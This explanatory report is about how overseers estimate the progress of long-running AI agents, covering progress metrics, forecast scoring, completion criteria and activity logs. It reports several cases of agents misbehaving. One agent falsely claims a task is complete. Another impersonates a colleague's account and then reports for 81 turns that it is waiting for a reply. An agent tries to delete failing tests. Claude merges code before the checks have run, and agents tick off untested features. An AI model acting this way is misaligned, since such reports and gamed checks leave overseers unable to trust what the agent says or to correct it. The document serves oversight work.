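# Estimating how close a long-running AI agent is to finishing its task

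## What it means for an agent to be close to finishing

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action through a tool, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Agents now work this way for hours on a single task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computing tasks, and the average run took about 239 rounds of the loop and 89 minutes, with a cut-off at 90 minutes. During such a run, somebody has to judge whether the agent is close enough to finishing to leave alone, or so far off that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Few tasks come with a direct measure of progress, so people estimate it from activity logs, the agent's own statements, trained models that score its steps, and checks on the work itself.

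### The loop, the controller and the overseer

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to building agents on the company's Claude models, describes a loop in which a program sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the history so far. The model replies with text, tool requests, or both. The program runs the requested tools, adds their results to the history and sends it back. The loop ends when the model sends a reply that requests no tool. A developer can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but neither cap applies by default, and a prompt as loose as "improve this codebase" can keep the loop going for a long time.

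This stopping rule does not depend on the environment state, which is the condition of the files, databases or systems the agent works on. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same design in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main product is often the code on the user's machine, but the loop stops and returns control to the user when Codex sends its last message, typically an announcement that the requested file now exists, regardless of the code's condition.

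A controller is the program or model that decides after each step whether the agent continues, stops or changes direction. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) separates the question of which action comes next from the question of whether the agent has already done enough. In the plain loop, the agent decides both. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents an alternative with a separate controller. The user writes a condition, and after every turn a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges the condition not yet met, met, or impossible. If it is not yet met, the agent takes another turn, with the controller's reason as guidance. This controller cannot run commands or open files, so if the agent writes that the tests pass without having run them, the controller can at best notice that the conversation contains no test output.

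The overseer is the person or system responsible for the run, who judges its progress from outside. An overseer needs a verdict after each step less often than a controller does, and more often needs a numerical estimate of progress that is accurate enough to tell a colleague when the work will be done or to decide whether to pay for another night.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) documents that many agent frameworks use signals from the model to help decide when to stop, and describes a case where this went wrong. An agent was repairing a simulated phone connection, and the task required a speed of at least 200 Mbps. The agent declared the task done when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the program stopped. A false completion claim is a statement like this one, that a task is done when the environment state shows it is not.

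### Why completion is often out of sight

In the phone case, anyone could have compared the two speeds. Many tasks offer no such pair of numbers.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion for having reached it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes much the same idea with a predicate $G$, a condition that is either true or false of each state. The task is complete when $G$ is true of the final state $x_T$. The state includes both the agent and its environment, and an observer sees only part of it, so there are several ways to lose track of how close the agent is to finishing.

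Sometimes nobody can write $G$ down. If a user asks an agent to make a program easier to maintain, no state counts as finished, because the agent can always tidy one more file. OpenAI therefore advises Codex users to pick goals larger than a single prompt but much smaller than an open-ended backlog, and to say when the agent should stop.

Sometimes $G$ is clear but the evidence lies outside the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Wang, Wen and colleagues retell a run in which an agent at a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. The real Alex Turner never received it, but the agent reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and its reports read as if a slow colleague were holding up the task.

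Sometimes an agent has not yet discovered all the work its task requires. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 tasks in which the agent must reproduce the behavior of a program it cannot inspect. The agent sees six worked scenarios, and the graders hold back three others. An agent that matches all six cannot tell during the run how much behavior it has yet to find.

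### Three quantities under one word

"Progress" can mean the share of the required work that is done, the probability that the run will eventually succeed, or the effort that remains. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes problems.

To compute the share, somebody splits the task into parts, gives part $k$ a weight $w_k$, and scores it $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The share is then

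$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

which is the formula Li and colleagues use in the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Suppose a task has four parts and the agent has completed three. With equal weights the share is 75%. If the last part counts double, the share is 60%, for exactly the same work. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) goes further and holds that progress has no objective ground truth in tasks that people judge only by their outcome. A share is always a share of somebody's list. It can also go down: *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) recomputes it after every step, treats missing evidence as work not done, and records a loss when an agent overwrites a correct entry.

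The probability of success is roughly the fraction of copies that would complete the task if the run were copied a hundred times at this moment and every copy continued. It depends on the agent and the budget as well as the remaining work, and it can change suddenly even when the remaining work does not. Remaining effort is the number of steps, hours or dollars between now and completion, including failed attempts.

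A small model in *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) helps show how much the three can differ. A task needs a series of progress events in a fixed order. At stage $j$, each call to the agent produces the next event with probability $p_j$, permanently ruins the task with probability $\pi_j$, and otherwise changes nothing, so the agent can try again. The agent gets through the stage with probability $p_j/(p_j+\pi_j)$, and the chance of finishing is the product of these fractions over the remaining stages. The average number of calls at a stage is $1/(p_j+\pi_j)$.

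Now take three runs that have each completed nine stages out of ten. All three are 90% done.

- In one, the last stage has $p = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.005$. The chance of success is 99%, and the stage takes about two calls.
- In another, both probabilities are 0.01. The chance of success is 50%, and the stage takes 50 calls on average before it ends one way or the other.
- In the last, $p = 0.01$ and nothing can ruin the task. Success is certain if the agent may try forever, but it takes 100 calls on average, and an agent with only 50 calls left succeeds about 40% of the time.

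If that $p$ is zero, the run stays at 90% until somebody stops it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) created impossible tasks of this kind by adding a blocker to solvable software repairs, for instance by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could clear the blocker, the agent gathered enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs, but 33.5% still used up their whole budget.

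Even without a blocker, a high share of credit is weak evidence that an agent will finish. Of the 782 runs in the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 50 reached the 95% of credit needed to pass, while 90 ended between 75% and 95%. Most runs that earned at least 75% therefore did not pass. These are final scores, so they do not give the odds that a run at 75% halfway through its time will pass. On the 30 reconstruction tasks of the later version, Li and colleagues found an average score of 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading.

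An agent can be close to finishing before it has completed any of its deliverables. Suppose an agent spends 300 steps on an intermittent crash, reading logs and trying to reproduce it, without changing any code. At step 301 it finds that two processes write to the same record at the same moment, which a one-line change would fix. The share of deliverables completed is still zero, but the agent is now likely to succeed within a few steps.

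An evaluator's scores therefore depend heavily on the question it asks. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models score single actions in 462 recorded runs of household tasks, with the whole run in view. When asked whether the task would succeed after the action, one model gave an average of 0.632 to actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.577 to actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the action had helped, it gave averages of 0.659 and 0.298. The similar averages for success are to be expected, because every action in a completed run shares the same outcome. Asking whether an action helped comes closer to measuring a change in the share of the work done than the share itself, but it distinguishes useful actions from useless ones much better than asking about success.

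### How to score a forecast

A forecast of success is a probability, and its calibration and discrimination can be judged separately. Forecasts are well calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the runs given a 70% forecast should succeed. They discriminate well when runs that succeed get higher scores than runs that fail. The table shows made-up forecasts for four runs, two of which succeeded.

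| Forecaster | Run 1 (success) | Run 2 (success) | Run 3 (failure) | Run 4 (failure) | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 1.00 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Forecaster A's squared differences are 0.01, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, which give a score of 0.175.

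Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It groups forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average forecast and its success rate, weighting each bin by its size. With one bin for forecasts below 0.5 and another for the rest, A's lower bin holds a single forecast of 0.20 for a run that failed, so the gap is 0.20. The upper bin has an average forecast of 0.733 and a success rate of 0.667, so the gap is 0.067. Weighting these gaps by one quarter and three quarters gives an ECE of 0.10. This example only shows the arithmetic, since different bins would give a different figure and four runs are too few for it to mean much.

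AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn success has a higher score than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with ties counting half. A wins on three of the four possible pairs and loses on the pair made up of runs 2 and 3, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5.

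B is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which run to stop. C ranks every success above every failure, but a controller that uses C's estimates and stops any run below 50% would never stop one. C is easier to fix. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as a reason for preferring it, so anyone with enough past outcomes can rescale C's estimates and keep their ranking. Rescaling can't give B a ranking. Real forecasters can resemble B. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one coding model's estimates had an ECE of 0.01 but an AUROC of only 0.58 after a rescaling that preserved their order.

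The Brier score combines the two qualities. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard breakdown as a calibration penalty, minus resolution (how far the success rates of differently scored groups lie from the overall rate), plus a term that depends only on the overall rate. B's calibration penalty and resolution are both zero, so its score is the last term, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is still better than C's score, so the Brier score alone can hide the better ranking.

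An agent that estimates its chance of success at each of 600 steps in a long run produces 600 forecasts but only one outcome to check them against. So testing calibration takes many runs, and extra forecasts from the same run are a poor substitute.

### Optimism bias

ECE ignores the direction of an error, which matters to an overseer. Optimism bias is the signed error, with the sign chosen so that a positive value always means the estimate was too hopeful. For the probability of success, Kaddour and colleagues calculate it as the mean estimate minus the fraction of runs that succeeded. Forecaster A's estimates average 0.60 where half the runs succeeded, so its bias is +0.10; C's is +0.475. B has a bias of zero, but a forecaster who is 0.3 too high on half the runs and 0.3 too low on the rest would too, so zero bias does not establish calibration.

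For the share of work done, the bias is the share the agent reports minus the share that checks confirm. If an agent reports 60% and checks confirm 45%, the bias is +15 percentage points, and someone may accept unfinished work. An inflated probability of success can lead people to keep paying for a run that will fail.

For remaining effort, the subtraction is reversed to actual minus predicted, because an optimistic forecast is one that is too low. An agent that predicts 40 more steps and needs 100 has a bias of +60 steps. A run that never finishes has no actual remaining effort to compare with the forecast. An average over finished runs therefore leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts and probably understates the bias.

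### A billing service at step 600

In an invented example used throughout, an agent is rewriting a company's billing service. The plan lists 40 features, including refunds, discounts and tax lines, and the budget is 1,000 steps. At step 600, the agent has marked 34 features done and reports that the work is 85% complete.

The 85% means that the agent itself has ticked off 34 of the 40 items on the list. The overseer can allow 400 more steps and wants to know whether the new service will work before they run out, which depends on how much work is left.

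## Writing down what counts as finished

The billing agent's 85% depends on which features are on the list and what each must do to be ticked off. "Refunds work" could mean that a refund button appears on the screen, or that the customer's balance is correct the next morning. An acceptance criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that a piece of work must meet to count as finished. For refunds, the criterion might be that refunding half of a paid invoice changes the balance, the tax line and the monthly report by the right amounts.

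In one Anthropic service, a separate model grades an agent's work. The instructions, *Define outcomes*, contrast a specific criterion, "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values", with a vague one, "The data looks good". The grader scores each criterion separately, and vague criteria give noisy scores. A user who has no criteria can show Claude a good example of the work, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into a list. Anthropic also has a command that keeps Claude working until a condition is met, and recommends that users state a measurable end state (such as an empty queue), a way to prove it (such as a test command that exits without errors), and anything that must not change along the way.

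### A list of 200 failing features

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes giving Claude a prompt as short as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. The job was too long for one context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so Claude worked on it in a series of sessions, each with no memory of the earlier ones. In early sessions, Claude tried to build everything at once and ran out of room halfway through a feature. Later in the project, Claude would start a new session, see that much had already been built, and declare the job done.

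Anthropic addressed this by having the first session list the required features before any were built. The list for the chat website had more than 200. Each entry has a one-line description, the steps for testing the feature, and a field called "passes", which starts out false. For the "New Chat" button, the steps are to click it and check that a new conversation opens, shows the welcome state and appears in the sidebar. Every later session reads the list to see what is still missing, picks one failing feature, builds it, tests it and changes the field to true.

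The prompt instructs these later sessions to change only the "passes" field and strongly warns them against removing or editing tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than a file of ordinary text. An agent can still rewrite the list despite both measures.

The agent also ticks off its own work in this design. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as done after running small tests of the code, without noticing that they did not work for a user. Results improved a lot once Claude had a tool for operating a browser and instructions to test as a human would. But Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through the tool, and features that relied on them had more bugs. A tick therefore means at most that the feature passed the tests the agent could run.

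In *autonomous coding*, a software package with the same two-part design, the number 200 is an adjustable setting in the first session's prompt, and the package suggests 20 to 50 features for a quicker demonstration. One finished feature raises the completion figure by 0.5 percentage points on a list of 200, compared with 3.3 points on a list of 30 for the same website.

### A contract before each sprint

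In March 2026 Anthropic published a second design, which splits the job among three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator builds the product in sprints, short blocks of work that each cover one feature. An evaluator then operates the running program through a browser, as a user would, and grades the sprint. Each criterion has a minimum score, and the sprint fails if it misses any of them.

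The planner deliberately leaves out technical details, because an early mistake would carry through into everything built on it. A feature such as "level editor" is then too vague to test, so the generator and the evaluator write a contract before each sprint. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, a talk by two Anthropic engineers, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) say the evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The two agents exchange files until they agree, and the generator writes code only after that.

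Anthropic tested the design on a request for a program for making retro video games. The planner turned one sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone, on the level editor, had 27 criteria. A single agent given the same prompt built a game maker that looked reasonable, but in play mode the characters did not respond to any key. The game in the three-agent version was playable. Prabaker and Wilson report that the three-agent run took about six hours and $200, more than 20 times the cost of the single agent. This is one comparison on one prompt, and the three-agent version also had a far more ambitious specification, so it can't establish how much of the improvement came from the contracts.

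In early runs the evaluator was too lenient. It found real problems, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that only appeared in unusual cases. Anthropic's engineer read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds until the grades seemed reasonable to him. Even then, it missed bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic still recommends a separate evaluator, because making one skeptical proved far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. The number of sprints passed therefore depends on how strict the evaluator is, so an overseer can't compare counts from before and after a change to its instructions.

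Newer models made parts of both designs unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic restarted it with a clean window at intervals. Opus 4.5 did not do this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the restarts became "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He kept the planner, because without it the generator built a program with fewer features. Prabaker and Wilson say, however, that listing hundreds of features at the start could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

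The evaluator was still useful at the end. Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours, at a cost of $124, and the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But without sprints, an overseer no longer has regular verdicts to count. If the evaluator first inspects a build after two hours, an overseer who checks after one hour has only the agent's own account of its progress.

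### Who may change the criteria

An agent that controls its own completion criteria can reach 100% by weakening them. *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes an agent that tried to get rid of failing tests by deleting the whole test suite. The programmer did not want to block edits to test files, since agents often have good reason to make them. Instead, he told the agent in one line of its standing instructions that losing test coverage is worse than a failing test, and the problem did not come back.

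Criteria can also fail when nobody tampers with them. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes telling Claude to write tests for every new behavior. Claude wrote 154 tests, but none covered the core flow of the website. It also found a way to merge its changes before the automatic checks had started, because the rule blocked merges only while a check was failing.

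Both cases are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens, but the precautions take little effort. One is to write at least one criterion that follows a user through the whole product, such as issuing an invoice, taking the payment and refunding it. Another is to hide some criteria from the agent. The first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, by Li and colleagues, gives little weight to the checks an agent can see. Most of the credit depends on hidden checks with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and rotated images, so code that handles only the visible examples scores poorly.

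Control over the list can also be shared. In *Define outcomes*, the user writes the criteria, and the grader works in a separate context window so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. In the three-agent design, the planner's specification sets the product's scope, and the generator and evaluator agree on tests within it. Because the generator proposes the tests for its own work, their strictness depends on the evaluator that reviews them.

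### Progress rates in benchmarks

Designers of agent benchmarks face the same choices, and usually publish a formula. *AgentBoard* (2024) breaks each task into a sequence of subgoals, describes the state that would show each one is complete, and compares the agent's current state with these descriptions after every round. Its progress rate is the highest score reached so far, so it never falls. *AgentQuest* (2024) compares states with a set of milestones, and its rate can fall on some tasks. Suppose an agent completes six of ten subgoals and then breaks two of them. A rate based on the best state so far stays at 60%, while a rate based on the current state drops to 40%. The best-state rate is useful for comparing models after the fact, but an overseer making a decision about a live run needs the current-state rate.

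*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* also records the completion step, the first step at which every subgoal holds. If a run reaches that step and the grader still fails it, a reviewer checks whether the finished state lasted and whether the agent gave the required final answer. This separates graders' mistakes from runs in which the agent completed the work and then spoiled it or never reported it.

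How finely the criteria divide the work can change the result more than the agent does. *MemoryArena* (2026) computes two scores from the same run. The hard score counts a subtask only if it meets all of its constraints, while the soft score gives each subtask credit for the fraction of its constraints that it meets. If a task has four subtasks with five constraints each, and the agent meets four constraints in every subtask, the hard score is 0% and the soft score is 80%. In *AgentQuest*, a task with a single milestone has a progress rate equal to its success rate, so the progress rate can't show how far along a run is. At the other extreme, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) averages 27 checkpoints per task.

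Smaller criteria show progress sooner, but someone has to write them all and decide how much each one counts. They usually get equal weight by default, so a typing fix counts as much as a database conversion. Some benchmarks adjust for this with rules for partial credit. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), for example, withholds half the score until every checkpoint passes.

Weights do not capture how much the items depend on one another. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) contrast a hundred independent renamings in a codebase with a change that has to pass through the database, the storage code, the interface and the client in turn. Ninety of the renamings are useful even if the agent stops there, but completing three of the four stages may leave a program that does not run. A mistake in the first stage may also not show up until the last.

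### The milestone method

Progress rates measure the share of work done. Milestones can also help estimate the probability of success, a method Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024 for tasks so hard that an agent almost never completes them. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, seeing one success takes a thousand full runs on average. It takes less compute to measure how often the agent gets from each milestone to the next and multiply those rates.

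Let $M_i$ be the event that a run passes milestone $i$, with the finished task as the last milestone, $M_n$. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of passing the first two is $P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)$. Repeating this step gives

$$P(M_1 \cap \dots \cap M_n) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n} P(M_i \mid M_1 \cap \dots \cap M_{i-1})$$

Suppose an agent doing a data migration must export the old records, convert them and reconcile the totals. Its probabilities of completing these stages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier stages succeeded, so its chance of completing the migration is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Once it has exported and converted the records, it has reached two thirds of the milestones and its chance of completing the migration has risen to 0.5.

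The method gets more information from the same number of trials. If a task has two milestones, each with a 10% chance of success, then 1% of runs succeed. With a hundred full runs, the estimate of that 1% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and often none of the runs succeed. With a hundred trials per milestone, the standard error is about 0.4 points.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 could complete often enough for the true success rate to be measured. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish. They also ran 100 trials per milestone, starting each trial from one of the agent's own runs that had passed the previous milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent gave every intermediate answer correctly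 and in order, the estimates were good, and the true rate fell outside the confidence interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and all ten estimates were too low. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs with every answer right, in order | Full runs with the final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
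| Freon volume | 0.556 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Scavenger hunt | 0.392 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Food sales | 0.769 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Fibonacci square | 0.248 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The formula itself is not at fault, since it correctly gives the chance of passing every milestone in order. The error comes from treating this as the chance of completing the task, which also includes every run that gets there another way:

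$$P(M_n) = P(M_1 \cap \dots \cap M_n) + P(M_n \text{ without all earlier milestones})$$

The last term cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only lower the estimate. On the Freon task, this lowered it by 33 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps follow one another closely, which favors the method. They expect a larger bias when the order is freer, such as when an agent can fix the bugs in a large program in any order.

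Progress rates are also unreliable when a task has multiple valid routes, because an agent that takes an unexpected route matches none of the prepared subgoals and appears stuck. *OSWorld 2.0* addresses this by comparing the final state with all checkpoints, in no fixed order. This works best when the checkpoints describe results, such as a correct balance, rather than the steps of one particular solution.

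The milestone method can also overestimate the chance of success if each trial starts from a clean state that a person has prepared, because in a real run the agent inherits its own earlier mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of 304 linked software bugs in which agents fixed 58.9% when each bug started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous changes. In another benchmark, scores were around 80% or higher for milestones attempted separately, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. An overseer who multiplies success rates from clean starts is therefore likely to be too optimistic about a long run, unless there are many other routes to success.

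Past runs of similar tasks provide a check on the estimate. If an agent makes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time, multiplying the four rates predicts that it will complete all four in 41% of runs. If it completes all four in 10% of runs, the prediction is about four times the actual rate. Peng and colleagues stress that such a gap alone does not show the cause, which could be clutter in the agent's context, damage from earlier edits or a forgotten goal.

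### Tasks with no finite list

Some goals, such as making a web page look better or a program run faster, have no finished state. For these, the usual substitute for a list is a score, with a rule to stop when the score is good enough or is improving too little to justify another round.

When a task has a target value, the score can measure how far the agent's result is from it. Li and colleagues give full credit to an agent that reproduces a published figure within a tolerance, and less credit the further off its result is. Someone has to choose the criteria if the target is a matter of taste. In Anthropic's web design experiments, an evaluator scored each page for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and the generator revised the page over 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose, then leveled off while there was still room for improvement.

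The rate of improvement can be more informative than the distance left to the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page needs a score of 8 and five rounds produce 5.0, 6.2, 6.9, 7.1 and 7.2. The page has reached 90% of the threshold, but the last three gains were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If each further gain is half the one before, the score will never pass 7.3. A controller could stop when the best score has risen by less than some minimum over the last few rounds, or when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds. The service in *Define outcomes* allows three rounds by default and 20 at most.

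Such a rule can stop a run too early. In one of Anthropic's runs, the generator had produced a polished but unsurprising page for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through, which the engineer considered a creative leap. He also regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so it makes sense to keep every version.

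### When the list grows

Scope growth is the discovery, during a run, of required work that the plan did not list. Benchmarks can be designed to rule it out. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on household-style physical tasks, gives some instructions only during the run, but it fixes the full set of required subgoals beforehand, including those the agent has not heard about yet. The total used to calculate progress therefore never changes. Someone overseeing real work has no fixed total, only the latest version of the plan.

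In the billing example, a comparison with the old service turns up ten features that weren't in the plan, so the list grows from 40 items to 50. The agent's 34 ticked items still count, but its share falls from 85% to 68%. An overseer who sees only the new percentage may think something broke. If the agent keeps reporting against the original list, it can reach 100% with ten features missing. Reporting both figures, 34 of the original 40 and 34 of the current 50, avoids both mistakes.

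The agent also needs somewhere to record such discoveries. Anthropic's first design let sessions change only the "passes" field, so an agent that found a missing feature could not have added it. A safer rule lets the agent add items freely but requires the overseer's approval to remove or weaken one. The remaining work also grew much more than the fall in the percentage suggests. The agent had six features left to build and now has 16, with the same 400 steps to build them in.

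## Reading activity data such as steps, time and commits

The simplest way to judge whether 16 features fit into 400 steps is to look at how fast the agent has worked so far. The program that runs the agent already records most of what happens in the loop. Surface telemetry is this automatically logged activity data, such as steps, tokens, time, commits (saved batches of code changes) and ticked items. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes such a logger, which is part of a framework for running agents on small language models. The logger records 18 types of event, including the start and end of each tool call, failed validations, and each time the history outgrows the context window.

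| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | How much of the step budget is gone | Whether the steps advanced the work |
| Tokens and cost | Spending so far | What the money bought |
| Elapsed time | Whether a deadline is at risk | Whether the agent was working or waiting |
| Tool calls and errors | Which tools the agent used and how often they failed | Mistakes that produce no error message |
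| Commits and lines changed | When and how much the code changed | Whether the changes are correct or will last |
| Ticked items | What the agent counts as finished | Whether the items meet their criteria |

Except for ticked items, activity data doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of its own work, whereas its estimate of how long a task will take does. But activity data can look the same for very different runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two agents that worked on the same one-line bug and took 37 and 36 steps. One fixed it with a single edit, while the other edited the code many times, introduced 28 syntax errors and failed.

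### Long runs and failed runs

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared several coding agents and found that their failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than their successful ones. A long run may therefore suggest that an agent is failing, but it does not prove it.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the lengths of failed and successful runs, using 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 software repairs. For all 19 agents, the agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs on the same repair, using the 416 repairs that some agents completed and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs.

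Neither comparison holds both the agent and the task fixed. Failures in the first come mostly from harder tasks, which take every agent longer, while failures in the second come mostly from weaker agents, which may submit their work sooner. An overseer usually knows the agent but not the difficulty of the task, so the first comparison is closer to the overseer's situation. An unusually long run is therefore a sign that the task is hard and failure is more likely, even if the extra steps did no harm.

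### Two estimators that use the log

The EffGen logger turns its events into a progress figure. Each event $e$ has a weight $w_e$, which is 1 for a subtask and 0.1 for a tool call, and events still in progress count half:

$$P(t) = \frac{\sum_{\text{finished}} w_e + 0.5\sum_{\text{running}} w_e}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_e}$$

It then divides progress by the time since the start, $t_0$, to get an average speed, and assumes that the rest of the work will go at that speed:

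$$\text{ETA} = t + \frac{1-P(t)}{v(t)}, \qquad v(t) = \frac{P(t)}{t-t_0}$$

The remaining time is therefore the elapsed time multiplied by $(1-P)/P$. For the billing agent, we can treat each feature as a subtask, leave out the tool calls and measure time in steps. With 34 of 40 features ticked, $P$ is 0.85 and the forecast is 600 × 0.15/0.85, or about 106 more steps. Adding the ten newly discovered features to the list lowers $P$ to 0.68 and raises the forecast to about 282 steps. Both forecasts are within the remaining 400 steps.

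Including tool calls can badly distort the figure. A plan lists subtasks in advance, but a tool call normally enters the log only when the agent makes it. If the total covers only the events logged so far, each finished call adds the same weight to the completed work and to the total. Suppose the billing agent has made one successful call per step. Its 600 calls weigh 60, more than all 40 features combined. Its progress on the original plan becomes (34 + 60)/(40 + 60), or 94%. An agent that had made 600 calls without finishing a single feature would score 60%.

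Even without this problem, the forecast assumes that the list of work is complete and that the agent will keep up its average speed. Srivastava and colleagues mark the finishing time as unknown until progress reaches 10% and call later estimates heuristic. The assumption about speed has a poor record in databases. Li, Nehme and Naughton (2012, *GSLPI*) built two progress indicators into the same commercial system and traced their strikingly similar errors to a shared assumption that future speed would be uniform.

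Another approach estimates the total from past runs instead of a list. JS², a scheduler that Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *JS²*, shares a few processors among many agents. Serving the agents closest to the end first shortens the average wait, so the scheduler needs an estimate of each agent's remaining steps. At step $k$ it notes the type of task and the agent's workflow, and searches the newest text for keywords that signal an error, a retry, completion or termination. It then looks for past runs that had the same signals at steps $k$ and $k-1$. If there are none, it matches on the signals at step $k$ alone, and if that fails too, only on the task type, workflow and step number. The estimate is the average number of steps that the matching runs still had ahead of them:

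$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}(N_i - k)$$

Here $H$ is the set of matching runs and $N_i$ is the length of run $i$. If four matching runs ended at steps 34, 40, 46 and 60, they had 4, 10, 16 and 30 steps left at step 30, and the estimate is the mean, 15.

This estimate assumes that the new run resembles the old ones. It also counts the steps until a run ends, so unless the records contain only successes, it mixes steps to completion with steps to failure. When the agent has written a plan of $P$ steps, JS² uses $P-k$ instead of the history. This assumes that the plan is right, and the result becomes negative if the agent takes more steps than planned, such as −5 at step 45 of a 40-step plan.

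Wen and colleagues found that JS² correctly picked which of two tasks had fewer steps left in 84.1% of pairs overall. It was right for 100% of pairs in a workflow with explicit plans, but only about 75% in the other two workflows, where guessing would give 50%. This was enough for scheduling, since tasks took 44.5 seconds on average, compared with 43.0 seconds when the scheduler had the true number of remaining steps. But an overseer who has to promise a finishing time also needs to know how far off the estimates are, which can't be judged well from ranking accuracy.

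### Activity that does not advance the work

Wang and colleagues distinguish the required length of a task from its realized length, and note that repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into one that takes eighty. An overseer who expects twenty operations and has seen twenty may think the agent is done when it has sixty left.

How long a run looks also depends on what the overseer counts. In the run where an agent waited 81 turns for a colleague it had never contacted, the log contains 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the agent changed only two things outside itself.

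Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined how much of a failed run comes after the run is effectively lost. They ran seven models from 2025 on 89 command-line tasks, and annotators marked three points in each of the 1,184 failures: the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the run never recovered (median about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). The median failed run was 27 steps long, so roughly half of its activity came too late to matter. The annotators worked in hindsight, and a run that never recovered might still have been recoverable.

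In one of these runs, an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. Nothing in the log looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and found that it was outside the project. Until then, a count of files written would have shown steady progress.

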